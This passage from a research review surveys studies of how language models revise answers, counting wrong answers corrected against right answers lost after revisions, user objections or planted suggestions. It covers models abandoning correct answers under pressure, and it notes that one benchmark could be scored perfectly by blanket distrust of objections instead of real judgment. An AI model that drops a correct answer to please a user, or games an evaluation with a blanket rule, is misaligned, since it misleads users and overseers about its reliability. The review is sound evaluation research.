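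Studies in which models review their own work usually count both the wrong answers they correct and the right answers they spoil. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, had six models revise their answers up to five times. With multiple-choice questions, the answers rarely changed. When the models wrote free text, the first revisions corrected many answers, but later ones spoiled more and more right answers, which a test with only one revision would not show.

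| Study | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Don't Blame The Preferences* | Right answers lost after an objection | Wrong answers corrected after an objection |
| Ma and colleagues | Right answers lost under pressure, wrong ones corrected by evidence | False or conflicting evidence |
| Stav and colleagues | Changes in both directions, as shares of all questions | Suggestions and planted errors |
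| Bilal and colleagues | Changes in both directions, for single attempts and for a vote among eight | Suggestions, planted errors and false criticism that leaves the answer unchanged |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Changes in both directions after each revision | Suggestions and planted errors |
| Nam and colleagues | Accuracy with nothing planted and with wrong answers planted | The trained models' response to correct suggestions |
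| Gupta and colleagues | Use of correct and wrong suggestions, before and after training | Suggestions with evidence, and models that reason before they answer |
| Huang and Zhang | Changes after an objection, minus changes without one | The effect of training |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | H, F, d' and c | The effect of training, and errors that the visible evidence doesn't reveal |

Bilal and colleagues' method takes the most common of eight answers, which can hide harm to individual answers. They found that revision sometimes spoiled more individual answers than it corrected, even though the most common answer became more accurate. Someone who asks a model once gets only one answer, so the effect on individual answers matters more to them.

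Some test designs make overcorrection impossible. In one comparison in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) used the known solutions to decide which answers a model should redo. The model never reconsidered a right answer, so it could not replace one with a wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues come closest to measuring whether a model changes its mind for good reasons. But in their test the user's objection is always wrong and the note is always right, so a model could get a perfect score by distrusting every objection and believing every note. Adding false notes and correct objections would fix this, because the model would then have to judge each message by its content.
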